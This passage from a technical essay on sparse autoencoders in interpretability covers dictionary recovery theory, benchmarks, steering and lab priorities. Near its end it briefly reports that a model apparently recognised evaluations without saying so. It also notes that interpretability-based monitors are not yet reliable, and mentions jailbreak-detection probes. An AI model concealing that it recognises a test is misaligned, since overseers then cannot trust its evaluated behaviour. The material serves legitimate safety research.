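The l1 objective gives no natural stopping point for splitting. If a sample uses two atoms with weights a and b, a single atom in the sample's direction can reconstruct it with a weight equal to the sample's length, which is less than a + b unless the two atoms are parallel. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one atom for each direction from the decoder bias in which data lie, ignoring samples within λ of the bias. With enough spare latents, the true dictionary is no longer optimal.

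Too few latents cause the opposite error. Suppose one latent has to represent both a parent and a child feature. Their atoms are perpendicular, both have weight 1, and the child is present in 20% of the parent's samples. Without a bias or penalty, the atom with the lowest squared error points 13 degrees away from the parent, towards the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect feature hedging in 2025. Dorrell's condition on residuals also implies that an optimal dictionary with an atom for dogs but none for labradors must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog atom, even if the two are perpendicular. Extra latents reduce hedging, but absorption increases with width, so no width avoids both.

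The learned atoms also depend on k, the number of latents that may be active per sample. Suppose two perpendicular atoms each occur alone in 40% of samples and together in the other 20%, always with weight 1. An autoencoder with two latents that may use only one per sample has an average squared error of 0.2 with the true atoms. Keeping one atom and turning the other 22.5 degrees towards it lowers the error to 0.117. If the autoencoder may use both latents per sample, the true atoms give zero error, but so does any pair at a wider angle with both true atoms between them. Minimizing the error therefore gives wrong atoms when k is low and leaves them undetermined when k is high. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported that trained autoencoders mix features when k is too low or too high.

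The first-letter tests on Gemma fit this pattern. With few active latents, the letter latents were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, and raising the number made them catch most words but also respond to wrong ones. Average scores were highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number varied by letter, and no autoencoder matched the linear probe.

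### Whether the true dictionary has the lowest loss

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They conclude that it generally fails to recover the true codes unless the features are so sparse that almost every input with an active feature has only one. They prove that, in that limit, the true dictionary minimises the loss if no two atoms have a positive inner product.

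One of their examples of failure uses the three atoms at 120 degrees from the earlier sections. The true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). But no method could recover the true code from y, because subtracting 0.3 from every weight gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which produces the same y with fewer atoms. The encoder's actual error is missing atom 2 in that sparser code, the one-layer problem described earlier.

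The condition that no two atoms have a positive inner product severely limits the number of atoms. At most 2d vectors in d dimensions can meet it, so Gemma-2-2B could have at most 4,608 atoms. Sparsity still helped in simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the condition cannot hold and the theorem gives no guarantee. Latents responded to fewer features as the data became sparser. Cui and colleagues also found that giving less weight to the activation dimensions that mix the most features improved recovery on data with low sparsity.

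They also state that the minimum is unique if there are as many latents as atoms, which is not true in general. One counterexample has four atoms in the plane, pointing right, up, left and down, and four latents. Rotating all four latents by 45 degrees gives an autoencoder that reconstructs every vector exactly, since any vector is a non-negative combination of two neighbouring latent directions at right angles. A sparsity penalty would exclude this solution, because a sample with one true atom of weight 1 would then have an l1 norm of 1.41. More generally, without a sparsity constraint, 2d latents in opposite pairs can reconstruct all activations perfectly, whatever the true dictionary is.

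Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder weights to differ. They replace the loss with a simpler one that sums the errors on inputs containing a single feature. If inputs have at most s active features on average, the two losses differ by at most s² times the largest squared error on any input. This bound is informative only when s is well below 1, which means most inputs contain no feature. They show that in this regime an autoencoder with spare latents can reach zero loss without recovering any true atom.

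Tang and colleagues also describe points where training can get stuck, and prove that such points exist for every grouping of features onto shared latents that the encoder can produce. For example, suppose two perpendicular atoms occur one at a time, and one latent responds to both while the other is dead. If the live latent's atom is (0.5, 0.5) and its encoder row is (1, 1), changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. The loss also stays the same if the live latent turns gradually towards either atom, so the main obstacle here is the dead latent. Restarting dead latents removes that obstacle, and it lowered the final loss of an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

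Some autoencoders still recover most atoms in favourable conditions. Tang and colleagues tested autoencoders with 16,000 latents on data built from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features active at a time. A TopK autoencoder matched 84.9% of the features with a similarity of at least 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders matched none. Their best similarities averaged 0.21 and 0.24, not far above the roughly 0.15 that random directions would reach. However, the comparison used the encoder's rows, which can differ from the atoms when the weights are untied, so the ReLU dictionaries may be better than these scores suggest.

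*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* contains the most direct positive guarantee. It covers a training algorithm as well as a loss, and proves that for each true atom, at least one latent converges to nearly the right direction within a constant number of steps. The conditions are:

- The number of active atoms per sample stays constant as m grows, and all atoms are about equally common.
- Each atom often has a large enough weight.
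- The atoms have independent random Gaussian entries.
- Among the samples that contain one atom, the share that also contain any given other atom is far below 1/√m.

For m = 16,384 atoms, the overlap limit of 1/√m is about 0.8%. An elephant atom that never occurs without the animal atom has an overlap of 100% with it. Even independent atoms have an overlap of about 0.6% if 100 are active at once, which is close to the limit. In simulations with 256 atoms, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached 1/√m, so the condition seems to matter in practice.

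The algorithm also differs from normal training. Each latent has a fixed negative bias and learns almost independently of the others. This makes the proof possible but wastes latents, because several can converge to the same atom. For 384 atoms, with three active at a time at equal weights and each latent active on 1% of inputs, the theory would require roughly 400 million latents. Simulations of the same size needed only about a thousand when the latents interacted as they do in normal training.

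### What training finds

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, measured how often ordinary training recovers a known dictionary. The data had 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions. In a chosen share of 128 pairs, one atom was nested, meaning it could occur only with the other. When no atoms were nested, about eight were active at a time. Theory for two features predicts that the best dictionary merges a nested pair, so the experiment was meant to find the point at which training switches from recovering atoms to merging them.

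In 200 training runs that followed the planned protocol, no autoencoder recovered the full dictionary and none learned a merged atom. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the learned atoms were far from the true ones. The table gives averages for four of the ten settings. Unrelated random atoms would have a median similarity of about 0.35.

| Nested pairs | Penalty λ | Latents | True atoms matched at 0.95 | Median best similarity | Code density relative to truth |
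|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 15 times |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 19 times |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 28 times |
| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 10 times |

Training for twice as long barely changed the result. Plascencia then ran 3,300 more fits with the small random batches that practitioners normally use, covering all 165 planned combinations of nesting, penalty and width. Again there were no full recoveries and no merged atoms. A third of these runs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered everything. Nesting made little difference, but nested atoms were also rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

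Training may well have missed the true dictionary because the loss has its minimum elsewhere, in which case better optimisation would not help. In this setup, 128 latents in 64 opposite pairs reconstruct every vector exactly, with an average l1 norm of about 27, compared with 12 for the true codes. At λ = 0.001 the difference adds only 0.015 to the loss. For the true dictionary to do better, half the squared error from its one-layer encoder would have to be below roughly 0.015, when half the average squared length of the data is about 9. The encoder would have to reconstruct 99.8% of the squared length from the true atoms in one step, despite heavy interference among eight active atoms in 64 dimensions. It may be unable to do this, which would make the true dictionary a poor solution. Plascencia does not identify the cause, but lists the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample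 and the optimisation path as possibilities.

The results also depend on the number of atoms per dimension. Plascencia's data had four, while the data in Tang and colleagues' test, in which TopK did well, had 1.3. The autoencoders also differed, since Plascencia tested only ReLU with an l1 penalty. Neither experiment shows which case is closer to a language model, whose true number of atoms is unknown.

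### The best case for recovery

The results so far assume the linear sum y = Dx. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, October 2026) derives it for networks trained to classify. The derivation assumes that hidden variables x generate each input through some invertible, possibly very non-linear process, and that the probability of each label depends on x through a linear map followed by a softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. It also assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training reaches the global minimum of the classification loss.

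Under these assumptions, the network has to undo the non-linear process to predict the labels well. If the final layer has at least as many dimensions as the rank of the labels' linear map, the part of its activations that affects the output is a linear function of x. With fewer dimensions, the best solution is generally non-linear, so the theorem supports the first premise only when this layer is wide enough.

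The hidden variables x can still outnumber the dimensions, because the labels may depend only on a compressed version of x. Zhou and Klindt prove that the network's map D then sends the same vectors to zero as the true compression, and so has the same spark. If x has at most k non-zero entries and the spark exceeds 2k, each activation has a unique k-sparse code. In simulations, the Lasso recovered the codes almost perfectly when trained with access to the true variables.

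This makes the code unique for the learned map D, but a researcher who sees only activations also has to find D. The theorem doesn't require supports to vary, so a child feature that never occurs without its parent feature remains a problem. It also applies to the layer that feeds a linear output, while many sparse autoencoders work on middle layers.

When Zhou and Klindt ran dictionary learning without access to the true variables, the correlation with those variables was about 0.86 when each sample had one active variable, and notably lower when samples had more. Even with one active variable, where enough samples determine every atom, the algorithm recovered the variables less accurately than the data allowed.

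## Whether a recovered atom is a feature the network uses

Suppose that all the premises hold and training returns the only dictionary that fits the activations. Some of its atoms could still play no part in the network's computation. A researcher who calls an atom a feature of the model may be claiming any of three things:

- The data determine the atom, so any other dictionary that fits as well also contains it.
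- The atom has a meaning that people can put into words.
- The network computes with the atom, so its output would change if the atom's weight did.

The uniqueness theorems can establish only that the data determine the atom, because they use only the activation vectors. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the later layers compute 2y₁ + y₂ from an activation vector y. The data can determine all three atoms, and atom 3 may have a clear meaning, such as the text being in French, but the later layers' output does not depend on it. If they computed y₃ instead, the output would depend only on atom 3. If they computed y₁ + y₂, it would depend on atoms 1 and 2 but would be the same for equal amounts of either. Dictionary learning would return the same atoms in all three cases, because the activations are the same.

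Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, so it supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top are about the network's computation, and supporting them requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

### Testing descriptions

Researchers usually test an atom's meaning by describing its latent in words and checking the description against text. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate text that activated a latent from 0 (unrelated to the description) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). This checks whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. A latent for words starting with S could therefore score well even if it was inactive for *short*.

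An average score over randomly chosen latents can also mislead because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team point out, it does not penalise latents that are active very often but hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of latents have perfect descriptions (score 1) but are each active on only 0.1% of tokens, while the other 10% have useless descriptions (score 0) and are each active on 10% of tokens. The average score is 0.9, but only about 8% of the latents active on a typical token have a good description.

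A latent can have a good description even when the network has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2 showed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. By automated scoring, the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that the input is still text. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and traces of that vector survive the random layers, so a latent can respond to one particular token. A description of that latent can be accurate about the text without being evidence of anything the network learned to compute.

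### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens, and compared normal training with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions, and training adjusts only the encoder.
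- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched normal training. In BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, it scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.73 on RAVEL, the test that edits one attribute of an entity. Normal training scored 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72. In JumpReLU autoencoders, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training.

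But a similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn by 37 degrees, so an atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. A random atom in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given direction. Soft-frozen dictionaries can therefore learn a great deal, so their scores do not show that random atoms do just as well.

The fully frozen versions are a better test of that, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained only 58% of the variance with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, while normal training scored 0.72 to 0.74. RAVEL averages the success rates for changing the target attribute and for leaving the others alone, so replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo would score about 0.5, and so would changing nothing. Measured from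 0.5, the frozen decoder's improvement was only a third to a half of that from normal training.

In sparse probing with 225 active latents, the frozen decoder and normal training both scored 0.70 when the classifier could use only one latent. This is weak evidence about the atoms, because probing uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is the relevant control, and it still scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents also had interpretability scores above 0.7.

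Korznikov and colleagues use these results to criticize the benchmarks, not sparse autoencoders as such. A score of 0.70 on sparse probing is weak evidence about a dictionary if a random one gets the same score. A large lead over the frozen versions would be much stronger evidence.

### Changing a latent's value

Interventions test whether the network responds to an atom. Raising latent i by c adds c times atom i to the activation vector, and the later layers then run as usual. For example, when Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Intervening on latents related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy also changed the model's output in ways that fitted the latents' descriptions.

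Successful steering is better evidence of use than any description. In the network that computes 2y₁ + y₂, changing the weight of atom 3 would have no effect, however well its description scored. When steering works, later layers must be responding to the added vector, and if the effect fits a description written beforehand, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Adding an atom to an activation can change the network's output even if the atom isn't exactly the direction the network uses. For example, if the later layers respond to a direction that has a similarity of 0.6 to the atom, adding the atom with a weight of 16.7 moves the activation as far along that direction as adding the direction itself with a weight of 10. The rest of the added vector may have no visible effect. Such partial alignment could also be why soft-frozen dictionaries did well on RAVEL.

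Steering a latent at ten times its normal maximum is also weak evidence of its effect on ordinary text. To measure that effect, a researcher can set the latent to zero on inputs where it is normally active and compare the result with that of removing a random vector of the same length. Overlap between atoms makes this comparison harder to interpret. In the three-atom example, y = (0.75, 0.433) contains atom 1 with weight 1 and atom 2 with weight 0.5. Removing atom 2 leaves (1, 0), which raises the inner product with atom 1 from 0.75 to 1. The output of a later layer that depends only on this inner product would change, even though the weight of atom 1 has not. If removing an atom has no effect, the network may still use it, because other directions may carry the same information.

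Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features capture the model's computations. Steering also works with directions that no autoencoder has learned. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering with a model's own neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

### Neurons as a known dictionary

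A neuron in a feedforward layer adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the layer's output is exactly Dx (plus a constant in some models), where the columns of D are the neurons' output vectors and x contains their activations. In most transformers, such a layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, which makes D an overcomplete dictionary. D is part of the network's weights, so it does not have to be estimated, and the network uses its atoms by construction. But x need not be sparse, and it is an open question whether the atoms have clear meanings.

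Researchers have usually held that individual neurons are not interpretable. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that modern models are different. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures measure different things.

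Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons are a much weaker reason to expect superposition, and therefore to learn a dictionary. However, the audits rely on judgments of meaning, so they need controls like those used for autoencoder latents.

### How signal processing judged a dictionary

Engineers judged a dictionary by how well it performed a task such as denoising. They added noise to a clean picture, computed sparse codes for the noisy patches and compared the reconstruction with the original. Sparse coding removes noise because a few atoms can represent each clean patch, while random noise spreads over all directions. If an 8 by 8 pixel patch uses four atoms, and the noise doesn't change which four are chosen, least squares keeps only about 6% (4/64) of the noise's squared length.

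There is no clean version of an activation vector to compare a reconstruction with. The closest test is SAEBench's loss recovered metric, which runs the model on the reconstructions. But the autoencoder may remove useful information rather than noise. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes for harmful requests did significantly worse on new kinds of prompts when they used reconstructions instead of the original activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as the probing study described earlier, also suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness in practice.

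The compression that sparse coding provides carries over directly to network activations. With ten of 4,096 atoms active, a code needs about 98 bits to record which atoms it uses and another 80 to store their weights at 8 bits each, while an activation vector with 512 entries of 16 bits takes 8,192 bits. Researchers can measure how much accuracy this compression loses, but good compression, like good reconstruction, does not show that the atoms are the true ones.

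The remaining classical test uses data generated from known atoms. When Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced K-SVD, they generated 1,500 samples from 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, with three atoms per sample. They counted an atom as recovered only if its inner product with a learned atom was above 0.99 in absolute value. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test with 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active per sample, and a similarity cut-off of 0.8.

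When all atoms were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. It did so with 32 atoms per dimension, eight times as many as in Plascencia's unsuccessful runs, so crowding alone does not prevent recovery. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 atoms while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some atoms were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common atoms. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Nobody can count recovered atoms this way for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial atoms also occurred independently of one another, unlike many concepts in text.

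### How laboratories weigh the method

With no known atoms to compare against, Smith and colleagues judged autoencoders in 2025 by a practical task, as engineers had judged their dictionaries. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, some with new jailbreaks. Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect. Classifiers using a single latent could not fit even the training data. Those using about 20 latents fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

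This failure could mean that the model has no single feature for harmful intent, in which case even the true dictionary would lack such an atom, or that the autoencoder missed the feature. Smith and colleagues count the result against the method either way, because a linear probe did find a useful direction. This result and negative results from other groups led them to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also doubt whether a set of true concepts exists for an autoencoder to find.

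They still consider autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. In this project, latents revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a classifier could have used to tell them apart. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with similar success using simpler methods. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

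Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks, which it sought by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspecting their activations matters more, and the team increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

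One of these tools is an autoencoder without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The code is text instead of a list of weights, so there are no atoms to identify or name. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the descriptions still need to be checked against other evidence. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers checked this with independent methods.
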